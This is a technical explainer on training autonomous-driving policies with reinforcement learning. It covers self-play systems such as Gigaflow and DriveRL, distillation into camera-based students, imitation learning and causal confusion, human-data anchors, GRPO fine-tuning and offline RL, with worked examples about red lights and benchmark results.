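The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the old policy had a 20% probability of braking in some state, and braking had a positive advantage. DriveRL sets ε to 0.2, so the objective stops rising once the new probability reaches 24%. At that pace, the policy needs at least nine updates to get from 20% to 90%.

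The limit is there because the recorded steps came from the old policy. If the new policy behaves very differently, it reaches states that the recordings don't cover, and the advantages no longer measure the results of its actions. Taking the minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If the probability of braking has fallen to 10%, the unclipped term is smaller, so training still raises it back up. The clip doesn't strictly cap the change in probability, because training on other steps alters the same network and can change the probability further.

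Most recorded steps contribute little to training. A car driving straight along an empty road does about as well as the critic predicts, so the advantage is close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard up to 80% of the steps in Gigaflow and keep those with the largest positive or negative advantages. While a policy still makes mistakes at red lights, the steps where it approaches them should be among those kept.

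### Varying the lights

The simulator also has to vary how long each light lasts. If every yellow in training lasts four seconds, the policy can learn that a car 50 m from the line at 14 m/s should keep going, because it will reach the line in 3.6 seconds. At a real junction with a three-second yellow, the same car would cross the line 0.6 seconds after the light turns red, although it could have stopped comfortably. A policy with a memory can also learn to set off after a fixed wait without checking the colour. Randomising the durations makes these shortcuts unreliable, so the policy does better by responding to the light itself.

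The range of durations also matters. If a yellow lasts only 0.5 seconds, the minimum in Sisask and colleagues' Tartu simulation, a car 10 m from the line at 14 m/s can neither cross it in time nor stop, since stopping would require braking at 9.8 m/s². By then the policy incurs the penalty whatever it does, so its best response may be to approach every green light slowly. The simulation's maximum of 10 seconds gives the policy little practice at waiting for a full minute. Designers can avoid both problems by drawing the durations from real signal plans and adding some variation.

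### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion kilometres

Gigaflow, the Apple system that Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce, relies on speed more than on realism. It runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. One training run takes under ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the reported rate of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than about $8,000.

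The simulated worlds are simple. Road users start at random places on one of eight maps and travel to random destinations. The maps have 136 km of road in total, and the program stretches, shears and flips them for variety. Nobody scripts the scenarios, and the training uses no recordings of human drivers. A single network with six million parameters controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian.

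Each road user has its own randomly drawn reward weights, a method that Sisask and colleagues later used in Tartu. The policy can't observe anyone else's weights, so a car approaching a green light has to allow for cross traffic that may not stop. This is useful practice for real junctions. After training, engineers set the weights for safety and traffic rules high to get a law-abiding driver.

Some skills appeared only after very long training. In one test, a blocked road forced several lanes to merge into one. Cars in the far lane still could not merge reliably after 10 billion steps, but all of them succeeded after 100 billion.

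Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one trained policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. The policy beat the best specialist system on all three without further training. The nuPlan and Waymax results are stronger evidence that it can handle new roads, because it was trained on variants of CARLA's maps.

The researchers reviewed the policy's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios and judged that it had caused and could have avoided only five. They blamed most of the others on simulated drivers who swerved into the car or on scenes that began with a collision. In CARLA, they attributed 16% of the recorded infractions to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of every reported infraction.

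The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in a long simulated test. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable. In the test, every other road user was a copy of the same policy with its weights set for safety, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training. The policy also received the positions of other vehicles from the simulator instead of from cameras.

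Simulator errors matter more as the policy improves. The Gigaflow team found that the simulator counted some cars as off the road because they had touched gaps between neighbouring lanes in the map files, some under a millimetre wide. Nobody would notice such a fault when incidents were common, but late in training, rare bugs of this kind would have made up most of the recorded failures. The team repeatedly trained policies, reviewed their incidents and fixed the code. During training, it treated any point within 15 cm of the road as being on it.

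### DriveRL and 196,608 worlds

*DriveZero* trains DriveRL in simulations based on real traffic. Each drive starts in one of 922,703 scenes recorded for nuPlan, and DriveRL then controls the car. Its network weights start out random, and it is never trained to copy the human driver, although the recordings supply its starting positions and destinations.

The Xiaomi team ran 2,048 worlds on each of 96 graphics processors, or 196,608 at once. Each drive lasted 110 steps at five steps a second, which is 22 seconds. Training took 2,400 updates and about 21 hours, so the total simulated driving was

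2,400 × 196,608 × 22 s ≈ 10.4 billion seconds, or about 330 years

Gigaflow and DriveRL each used roughly 2,000 processor-hours. Gigaflow produced about 29 times as much driving with that computation, partly because it learns from every road user in the scene, while DriveRL by default learns from only one.

In half of DriveRL's worlds, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the other half a car-following model controls them. Once the policy drives differently from the recorded human, a replayed vehicle that entered the scene ten seconds into the recording might appear on top of the car. The simulator therefore adds a late vehicle only if the car is within 5 m of its own recorded position and faces nearly the same direction as in the recording, and if adding the vehicle would not cause a collision. The simulator also makes some vehicles ahead brake suddenly, at up to 10 m/s²,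 which is rare in real recordings.

DriveRL's mean score over the six nuPlan tests was 93.01, compared with 83.08 for replaying the human driver's recorded path. Most of the gap comes from the three tests with reactive traffic, where the recorded path can't adjust to vehicles that move differently than they did in the recording. In the three non-reactive tests, DriveRL led by 1.63, 4.01 and 0.47 points.

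Allowing more time for each decision raised the same network's mean score slightly, to 93.57. The program uses that time to sample up to 64 possible actions and simulate five steps after each, and it switches from the default action only if another looks clearly better. The search compares actions using the training reward, so it cannot correct anything the reward leaves out.

### Traffic made of copies

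A clear advantage of self-play over recorded or rule-based traffic is that improving the policy also makes the traffic around it more competent, so the difficulty rises without anyone having to design harder scenarios (*TerraZero*, 2026). Self-play has worked very well in games such as Go.

Self-play is less reliable for driving than for Go because driving is not a zero-sum game. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play came from variants of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal strategy learned against a copy is also safe against any other opponent. Drivers mostly share the goal of avoiding a crash, and many different conventions can achieve it. Two copies of a policy may both learn, for example, that the car going uphill waits when they meet in a narrow street.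 If one of them then meets a human driver who expects the opposite, the two cars can collide.

In the May 2026 benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, policies almost never hit their own copies but often hit other traffic. The benchmark measured this problem in 1,000 difficult scenes. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The table compares a self-play policy with a rule-based planner that tests 15 possible paths at each step.

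| Other traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| Car-following model | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Recorded vehicles that do not react | 38.8 | 20.6 |

The self-play policy lost 22% of its score when the car-following model replaced copies of the policy in the surrounding traffic. But the rule-based planner, which had never trained with those copies, lost 17%, so most of the drop may reflect harder traffic. The collision rates are better evidence of overfitting, because they were about ten times as high against the car-following model as against the copies.

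On nuPlan's ordinary scenes, the self-play policy scored 67.2 and the rule-based planner 92.1. Gigaflow had scored 93.8 on the same test, so self-play policies don't always do badly in unfamiliar traffic. The benchmark's designers attribute Gigaflow's higher score to its randomised reward weights and very long training. They had not yet added traffic lights or stop signs, so their results don't show whether a car would wrongly assume that cross traffic will stop on red.

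Simulations can also vary traffic by including road users that move differently. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, giving each type its own dynamics and reward. Pedestrians could wait at the kerb or occasionally jaywalk, and a car's collision penalty doubled if it hit a pedestrian. On a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the system scored 0.631, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow. A version in which all road users shared dynamics and rewards scored 0.604, which suggests that the differences helped.

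Even with realistic traffic, the policy may not drive as people expect. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) address it in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* by adding a little recorded human driving to self-play.

### Teaching a camera policy

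A policy trained in an abstract simulator can't drive from camera images because its input is a list of exact positions and light states. Reinforcement learning directly on images is slow, and the larger network of a camera policy makes every step slower still.

Researchers therefore use distillation, in which a teacher policy is used to train a student policy. The teacher learns to drive from privileged state, which is exact information that only a simulator or a labelled recording can supply. The student receives only camera images. For each image, it learns from a detailed target, such as the path to follow for the next four seconds, instead of a delayed reward.

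In *DriveZero*, the transfer works like this:

1. The program takes a moment from a recording for which it has both the camera images and the exact positions of everything nearby.
2. DriveRL receives the positions and a destination, and drives from there for 20 steps, or four seconds. The other vehicles follow the recording.
3. The student, also called DriveZero, receives images from four cameras, the car's own motion and a navigation command. It proposes 64 paths.
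4. Training adjusts only the proposal closest to the teacher's path, so different proposals can specialise in different manoeuvres.
5. A separate part of the network learns to predict how each proposal would score for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort and direction of travel.
6. On the road, the car would follow the proposal with the highest predicted score, and the teacher would no longer be needed.

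The student can fail where the teacher has information that the images don't show. Suppose a lorry hides the traffic light, which is red in 30% of such scenes. A teacher that has learned to obey lights plans to stop in those 30% and drive on in the rest, but the student's images look much the same every time. If training minimises the squared distance to the teacher's path, the best single path for the student is the average, which may end in the middle of the junction; if it minimises the absolute distance, the best path is the median, which is to drive on even when the light is red.

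DriveZero's 64 proposals can include both a stop and a path through the junction, and the scoring network has to choose between them. None of its six scores measures compliance with traffic lights, and one rewards progress, so it will select the stop only if it predicts a collision or another fault on the way through. One remedy is to hide the light from the teacher as well, so that the teacher learns to slow down when a signal may be out of sight. The student also receives only the current images, so it can't tell how long a yellow light has been showing.

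### Three kinds of student

Published systems differ mainly in whether the student drives while it learns. A student that only sees recorded scenes has the same weakness as plain imitation learning, because it never practises recovering from its own errors. If it stops a metre too far forward, the next image differs slightly from anything in training, and its next error may be larger.

In dataset aggregation (DAgger), the student drives while the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the correct response. The student then trains on these labels, including those for situations caused by its own mistakes. The drawback is having to render images for every place the student might go.

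| System | Teacher | Student's images in training | Who drives while the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach (2021) | Reinforcement learning in CARLA | One simulated camera | The student |
| Gigapixel (2026) | Self-play in an abstract simulator | Simple boxes and strips, then real images | The student, in every vehicle |
| DriveZero (2026) | DriveRL | Four real cameras | Nobody; the recordings are fixed |

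Roach established the approach for city driving, but its student learned and drove in CARLA, so it didn't have to cope with real images.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes Gigapixel, which uses simple graphics to make DAgger practical. Vehicles and pedestrians are boxes, and lanes are flat strips. The student controls every vehicle in the scene. To label a situation, the program copies the simulated world, lets the teacher drive in the copy for a few seconds, and gives the resulting path to the student. Afterwards, the researchers retrain the part of the student that processes images, using pairs of real and simple pictures of the same scene. They leave the part that plans the path unchanged, assuming that good driving in the simulation is also good driving in the real world.

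The researchers compared self-play with training on human recordings, using the same two network designs for both. On HUGSIM, self-play gave higher scores with each design. The design that proposes several paths scored 35.7 with human recordings and 38.5 with self-play. The simpler design, which outputs a single path, improved more, from 20.7 to 33.2.

DriveZero reached 39.4 on the same test without practice in a simulator. It used a different image network and teacher from Gigapixel, so its small lead doesn't show that driving while learning is unnecessary. Training on an additional 237,000 simulated scenes raised its score to 46.6.

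The Xiaomi team also tested where DriveZero's advantage comes from by training three students with a smaller image network, one on human paths, one on DriveRL's paths, and one on DriveRL's paths with additional destinations. They scored 93.92, 93.61 and 94.41 respectively on NAVSIM v1, a test based on real camera recordings. DriveRL's paths alone were therefore no better for training than the human ones. The gain came from the additional destinations, for which DriveRL generated alternative paths, such as a left turn where the car had gone straight. A recording of one human drive doesn't include these alternatives.

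### 95.3 on one test and 46.6 on another

The version trained with the additional scenes, DriveZero-Scale, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM v1, where the recorded human drivers scored 94.8, and 46.6 on HUGSIM. Although the two tests measure different abilities, they also use different scales and scenes, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much worse the car drives when its mistakes have consequences.

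NAVSIM v1 scores a single four-second path that the student plans from real images, without simulating what the cameras would record along that path. In HUGSIM, the car follows its path, receives new images from wherever it ends up, and plans again, so errors can accumulate. HUGSIM's scenes are reconstructed from recordings that DriveZero had not trained on, and some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar cameras and rendering.

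The narrow win over the human drivers depends on how NAVSIM v1 weighs progress:

| Score, out of 100 | Human driver | DriveZero-Scale |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the road | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The human drivers did better than the student on all three safety measures and lost points only for covering less ground. The Xiaomi team shows scenes in which the human hesitated on a clear road, and the student's path may well be better there. Someone who cares more about avoiding collisions than gaining a few metres would still rank the human first.

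On HUGSIM, DriveZero-Scale completed an average of 54.5% of each route. Its overall score was 81.9 on easy scenes, 60.5 on medium, 24.7 on hard and 27.6 on extreme. It had the best average of the systems compared, but there is no human score to compare it with.

NAVSIM v2, a harder successor to v1, includes a separate score for obeying traffic lights. DriveZero-Scale scored 99.3 in the first stage and 98.4 in the second, which starts from altered positions, even though its teacher had no reward for stopping at red lights. Every system in the comparison scored at least 97.6, so the measure hardly separates good drivers from bad ones.

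### From the simulator to Xiaomi's cars

A real car differs from a simulated one in how it moves as well as in its sensor input. DriveRL's simulated car responds to the accelerator and brakes with a short lag, which has a time constant of 0.2 seconds. If a real car's time constant is twice as long, it travels almost 3 m further when braking from 14 m/s. A policy that has learned to stop exactly at the line would then stop beyond it, unless it detects the longer lag early enough to brake harder.

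Engineers prepare for this by varying the car's behaviour from one simulated drive to the next, a technique called domain randomisation. They can change the strength of the brakes, the delay before they act, the car's size and the accuracy of its position estimate. Because no single braking distance works for all these versions, the policy learns to leave a margin or adjust as it brakes. If the range is too wide, the policy may instead drive every car as if it had the worst brakes.

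Training with simulated disturbances can lower a policy's benchmark score. In a self-play version of DriveRL, the Xiaomi team added three disturbances to training: missing vehicle histories, noise in the car's movements and sudden braking by vehicles ahead. The mean nuPlan score fell from 93.11 to 92.29. The benchmark doesn't include most of these disturbances, so it can't measure how much training with them would help on the road.

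For its real cars, the team trained DriveRL on Xiaomi's own recordings, with self-play, wide domain randomisation and the imperfect perception data mentioned earlier. The self-play version had scored about the same as the standard one on nuPlan, but the team expected traffic controlled by a learned policy to react more like real drivers.

The cars in the trial ran DriveRL itself, not the camera-only student. Separate software detected the surrounding traffic, built a map as the car drove and supplied the next points on the route, and DriveRL used this information to control the car. The trial therefore tested whether a policy trained on nearly exact information can work with the output of ordinary perception software, but it did not test the transfer to cameras described above.

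The Xiaomi team reports that it used a small fleet in real traffic, and it provides a video demonstrating the system on a crowded urban road. It gives no figures for distance driven, safety-driver interventions, collisions or red lights run.

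## Combining reward with recorded human driving

DriveRL and Gigaflow learned to drive without imitating human drivers, but Cornelisse and colleagues describe imitation learning as the dominant way to train driving policies. Recordings of human driving contain habits that are hard to write into a reward, such as how far to creep forward before a turn or how large a gap to leave for a merging car.

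Plain imitation maximises the average of

log π(a | o)

over recorded pairs of an observation o and a human action a. The result can look very human. SMART, a traffic model trained on Waymo's recordings, scored 0.755 on a benchmark of resemblance to real traffic, compared with 0.680 for a policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained by self-play alone. But when each model controlled every vehicle in the scene, SMART had a collision rate of 6.1% and the self-play policy 1.0%.

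### Errors that compound

A plain imitation policy's errors tend to grow because recordings rarely show how to recover from them. A car that enters a junction 4 degrees off course and does not correct its heading is about a metre out of place after 15 m.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six released driving models on ordinary turns, using three simulators that reconstruct camera images from real recordings. On NAVSIM, which scores single planned paths, four of the models succeeded in 86–95% of turns. When the same four had to drive the turns themselves, they passed only 9–68%, even though this test used a more lenient rule.

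Gao and colleagues then changed the car's heading by 4 degrees at the entry to turns that a model normally passed. When the change was in the harmful direction, the models failed a fifth to a third of those turns, depending on the model. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

Practice in situations created by a model's own driving helps whether the feedback is a reward or a corrected path. Without using reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues retrained part of an open-source lane-keeping model, first on recordings and then with DAgger, in which a teacher corrects the model's own driving. The model's pass rate in the training simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on recordings, then to 76% after DAgger.

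Another problem is that recordings contain few dangerous situations. Ten hours of driving at ten frames a second gives 360,000 frames, and a two-second emergency stop fills 20 of them. Ignoring those 20 frames has almost no effect on a policy's average training score. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) found that more data can make driving worse, because examples of common behaviour accumulate faster than examples of rare behaviour.

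### Starting because the neighbours start

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the driver's action in the recordings but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these recordings can predict braking from the light without detecting the pedestrian ahead. When the policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light does not brake for the pedestrian.

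A network can take a similar shortcut at a junction by copying the neighbouring lane instead of reading its own light. Suppose 1,000 recorded frames show a car at the front of a queue. In 960, the neighbouring lane's movement matches the car's own light, and in the other 40 the lanes have different signals. A network that copies the neighbouring lane makes 40 mistakes, fewer than the 50 made by one that reads its own light correctly 95% of the time.

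Weighing both clues does not solve the problem. If errors in reading the light are independent of what the neighbours do, the two clues conflict in about 86 frames, and following the neighbours is correct in 48 of them. Imitation therefore favours following the neighbours when the clues conflict, even if they are moving on a green arrow and the car's own light is red.

A reward can change this decision without improving the camera. If the light looks red while the neighbours move, the probability that it is red is 38/86, or about 44%. The car should stop, because this is far above the 5% threshold calculated earlier. The simulator has to include junctions where neighbouring lanes have different signals, or the shortcut will earn a high return in simulation too.

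A policy trained on recorded driving can also learn to stay stopped once the car has stopped. A 30-second wait contains about 300 frames in which the driver does nothing and one in which the driver sets off, so a policy that never moves from a standstill matches the driver in 99.7% of frames. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem and observed it in CARLA, where policies stopped too often and struggled to restart. To address this, they trained the image network to predict the car's speed as well, which pushed it to use visual clues such as the traffic light.

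More information can make causal confusion worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that trained one policy with the car's past positions and another without them. The policy with past positions predicted recorded actions better, but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of causal confusion, in which the policy repeats the driver's previous action.

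Using only the current image removes that shortcut, but *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) points out that it also removes information about the speed of surrounding vehicles. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists other remedies, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and using reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes.

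de Haan and colleagues used reward to find the real causes. They trained one network to imitate the driver while randomly hiding some of its inputs. With three inputs, such as the light, the neighbours and the car's speed, there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. The program then drives with different combinations and favours those with higher returns. This is practical when the inputs form a short list, but a camera image does not divide neatly into possible causes.

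Newer models still show signs of the problem. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real camera images and compared the paths that six released models planned with and without them. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian passed within 1 m of where that person would be. Restoring the pedestrian produced a clear avoiding response in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). Darkening the image also changed every model's path more, on average, than removing the pedestrian did.

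Most of those 787 cases combined an artificial speed of 4 or 8 m/s with images from a stationary car, which may have confused the models. Only 53 relevant cases used the recorded speeds, and a model took avoiding action in one of them. Yang and colleagues also examined single planned paths, so a model might still have braked later. An engineer could use the same method for traffic lights by changing the light's colour in an image without altering the neighbouring cars.

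### Training on both at once

The most direct combination adds an imitation term to the expected return:

J = E[G] + w × E[log π(a | o)]

The first average covers the policy's drives in simulation, and the second covers the recordings. The weight w determines how much copying matters. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, argued for combining reward with imitation to handle difficult driving scenarios. Cornelisse and colleagues observe that such hybrids typically still get most of their training signal from human data.

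The weight matters because human drivers sometimes break the rules. Suppose drivers in some recorded situation cross on red 2% of the time, and crossing lowers the return by 10. Imitation alone would reproduce the 2%. If q is the policy's probability of crossing, the combined objective for this one decision is

−10q + w × [0.02 log q + 0.98 log(1 − q)]

The best q is about 0.18% (18 crossings in 10,000 approaches) when w is 1, and about 1% (100 crossings) when w is 10. No finite penalty reduces the best q to zero, because the imitation term falls without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero. Designers can delete the violations from the recordings first, but they need accurate traffic-light labels, which nuPlan does not always provide.

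### Self-play with a human anchor

The imitation term above applies only in recorded situations. Another approach first trains an imitation policy, freezes it, and uses it as an anchor wherever the new policy goes. Training then penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which measures how much their action probabilities differ:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

The penalty depends on the order of p and q. Cornelisse and colleagues put the anchor first, while *SPACeR* puts the new policy first. The table shows both penalties for two simple choices.

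| Situation | Human anchor | New policy | Anchor first | Policy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late yellow | Stops 50% of the time | Stops 99% of the time | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Red light | Crosses 1% of the time | Crosses 50% of the time | 0.64 | 1.61 |

At a red light, it is more useful to put the policy first in the KL divergence than the human-driving anchor, because that order mainly penalises the policy for doing something people rarely do. The reverse order mainly penalises it for dropping something people often do.

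*SPACeR* also adds a reward, α log π_ref(a | s), for actions that are likely under its reference model. Without the KL penalty, this reward did not improve realism, which was 0.69 compared with 0.70 for the task reward alone. The KL penalty raised realism to 0.73. If 60% of drivers stop at a late yellow light, for example, the likelihood reward is highest for a policy that always stops, while the KL penalty is lowest for one that stops 60% of the time.

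In the main comparison, *SPACeR* scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the strongest imitation model. But the benchmark can lower a car's score for safely going straight where the recorded driver turned, and raise it for repeating errors in the recording.

#### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving an anchor needs. Their policy minimises

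L = L_PPO + λ × E[D(anchor ‖ policy)]

with λ at 0.075. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and then drove 10,000 unfamiliar scenes from Waymo's recordings. The first two result columns come from tests in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
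|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 52 days (SMART, no self-play) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data added little. The anchor policy trained on those 30 minutes drove poorly on its own, reaching its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. It helped by keeping self-play from developing strange habits. Policies trained with an anchor kept larger gaps and took an average of 64 steps to finish a drive, compared with 38 without one.

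The anchor also roughly doubled how often the car left the road, so total failures fell less than collisions did. The reduction in collisions was less consistent when other vehicles could react to the car. On the 200 most interactive scenes, with a car-following model controlling the other vehicles, the at-fault collision rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes of it and 3.6% with three hours. The uncertainty on each figure is about 0.4 percentage points, so three hours of data made no clear difference.

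The "thirty minutes" figure includes only the human actions that the anchor copied. Self-play also took its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 nine-second recorded scenes, or 125 hours. When self-play used only ten scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%.

The experiment provides little evidence about how the policy would handle red lights. The policy's inputs describe its own state, nearby road users and road segments, but not traffic lights, and its reward has no penalty for crossing on red. When a recorded driver stops at a light, the anchor can predict the stop only from other clues, such as the neighbouring cars. For use at real junctions, both the anchor and the policy would need the light's state as an input.

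### Fine-tuning a pretrained driving model

Some teams start with a large pretrained model and use reward only in the last stage of training. One such type, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and text and outputs a driving action or path, often after writing a short explanation. AutoVLA and Nvidia's Alpamayo models are examples. According to Gao and colleagues, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 both planned paths from recorded situations and received rewards from rule-based scores of those paths.

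A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the critic that PPO needs. For each scene, the model generates a group of G answers, and the program scores them. An answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four paths towards a red light score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and the last one crosses the line. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the advantages are about 0.69, 0.69, 0.34 and −1.71. Training makes the three stops more likely and the crossing less likely. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, give the objective as the average of

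(1/G) Σ min(wᵢAᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here wᵢ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, clipped as in PPO. The last term keeps the model close to its pretrained version π_ref.

The scores within the group have to vary. If all four paths cross on red and receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scene. If the score rewards progress but has no term for traffic lights, a path that crosses on red may get the highest advantage. A strong KL term also makes it harder to correct errors the pretrained model already makes.

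Oh and Lee tested whether written reasoning improves driving decisions. They trained models on accident videos to write a counterfactual, a statement of what would have prevented the accident, before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going. After GRPO, one model with this reasoning chose to stop in 41.9% of the scenes that required stopping, compared with 17.9% for the same model without the reasoning. But it kept going in 42.4% of the scenes where that was the right choice, compared with 65.8% without the reasoning.

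The model had become more cautious but no better at identifying danger. When Oh and Lee hid an object in the scene, the models changed their decisions about as often when the object was irrelevant as when it was the cause of the accident. A sensible explanation does not prove that the car braked for the stated reason.

A model fine-tuned with rewards on recorded situations also gets no practice in situations that its own driving creates. In Gao and colleagues' tests, AutoVLA passed 19%, 13% and 42% of turns in the three simulators, and Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66%, 28% and 42%. In one of the simulators, AutoVLA ran 32 of the 54 red lights it met. These figures describe the released models and do not isolate the effect of the reward. Isolating it would require testing each model before and after fine-tuning.

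### Learning from logs without a simulator

Offline reinforcement learning scores recorded drives with a reward function and improves the policy from those scores, without any new driving. A critic learns the value Q of each action from targets of the form

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next recorded state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Often nobody in the recordings took that action in that state, so the critic has to guess its value. Some guesses are too high, and a policy that looks for the highest value will tend to choose them. In a simulator, the policy would try the action and the poor result would correct the guess. With fixed recordings, the error stays and spreads to earlier states through the targets.

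The critic is likely to misjudge running a red light, because careful drivers rarely do it. The recorded driving may contain thousands of examples of the reward for moving but hardly any of the penalty for crossing on red.

One safeguard is to train several critics and penalize actions on which their estimates differ. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, subtract a multiple κ of the estimates' standard deviation from their average. Suppose three critics' estimates are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 for braking, and −2, 6 and 8 for crossing. Crossing has the higher average, 4 against 3. With κ = 1, the adjusted values are about −0.3 for crossing and 2.8 for braking, so the policy brakes.

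A second safeguard is to limit how far the policy may depart from recorded behaviour:

maximise E[Q(s, a)], subject to D(policy, recorded behaviour) ≤ ε

Selim and colleagues argue that this is not enough in traffic, because a path can be common in the recordings but only when other drivers behave differently. Suppose two cars approach a merge, and the recorded car gives way in half of such scenes and goes first in the other half. Both choices are then equally well supported. But suppose the other driver keeps going in 90% of the scenes where the recorded car gives way, and in only 2% of those where it goes first. Going first while the other driver keeps going is then poorly supported, and the mismatch is log(0.90/0.02), or about 3.8.

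Their method estimates this quantity with two classifiers. The first scores the car's path together with other road users' movements, and the second scores the path alone. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves the part that depends on the interaction. Selim and colleagues, two of whom work at the truck maker Traton, report better driving in interactive scenes on nuPlan and a related benchmark, and they tested the method on real trucks. The method never predicts whether another driver would have yielded, so it may reject a safe manoeuvre that is missing from the recordings.

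The choice of training frames can matter as much as the algorithm. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained seven policies on more than 100,000 of Waymo's recorded scenes with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that are unlikely in the recordings. He added an imitation term to keep training stable. Training sampled all frames equally for one policy and concentrated on dangerous, unusual or hard-to-predict frames for the other six.

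The best results came from favoring frames on which five small imitation policies disagreed. In simulation, this reduced the collision rate from 16.0% with equal sampling to 5.5%, which is still about one collision in 18 scenes. All seven policies used the same learning algorithm, so the comparison supports changing how frames are sampled but does not show whether reward improved on imitation.

### Rewards from preferences and takeovers

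People can often judge which of two drives is better even if they could not write a formula for it. A program can fit a reward R to such judgements by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

If 90% of judges prefer a drive that stops on red to one that crosses, their rewards differ by log 9, or about 2.2. At 99% agreement, the difference is about 4.6.

The difference in learned reward between two drives reflects how consistently judges prefer one to the other, not how much harm each could cause. If 99% of judges prefer stopping at a red light to running it, and 99% prefer a smooth stop to a jerky one, the learned reward treats running the light and stopping jerkily as equally serious faults. A policy could then run a red light to avoid two jerky stops. Designers can ask judges to compare such combinations directly, or use preferences only for comfort and keep a fixed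 penalty for violations.

*SPACeR* cites two uses of preferences in traffic simulation. Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained traffic models with human feedback. Tian and Goel (2025) derived preferences from recordings of human driving, which avoids paying people to compare drives.

Takeovers by safety drivers are another source of reward, as in Wayve's 2018 lane-following experiment. As Codevilla and colleagues note, safety drivers usually intervene when they see behaviour that could lead to danger. At a red light, the intervention may come two seconds after the car should have started braking. The absence of a takeover is weaker evidence, because a driver who lets the car roll through a red light on an empty road gives it the same reward as for a legal crossing.

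### Human data first or reward first

The best reason to start with human data is that safe driving follows conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow avoided such behaviour with nine individually tuned reward terms, each of which someone has to write and check. Recordings also give a policy that drives from camera images a useful starting point before it has received any reward.

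Supporters of reward alone can point to Gigaflow and DriveRL, which achieved their benchmark results without copying human actions. Their policies can practise situations that people rarely record, and they do not learn a driver's violations. Simulated practice also needs little hardware, since Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator runs 390,000 steps a second on one consumer graphics processor. In Cornelisse and colleagues' own results, most of the benefit of recordings came from the first 30 minutes, which weakens the case for large recordings.

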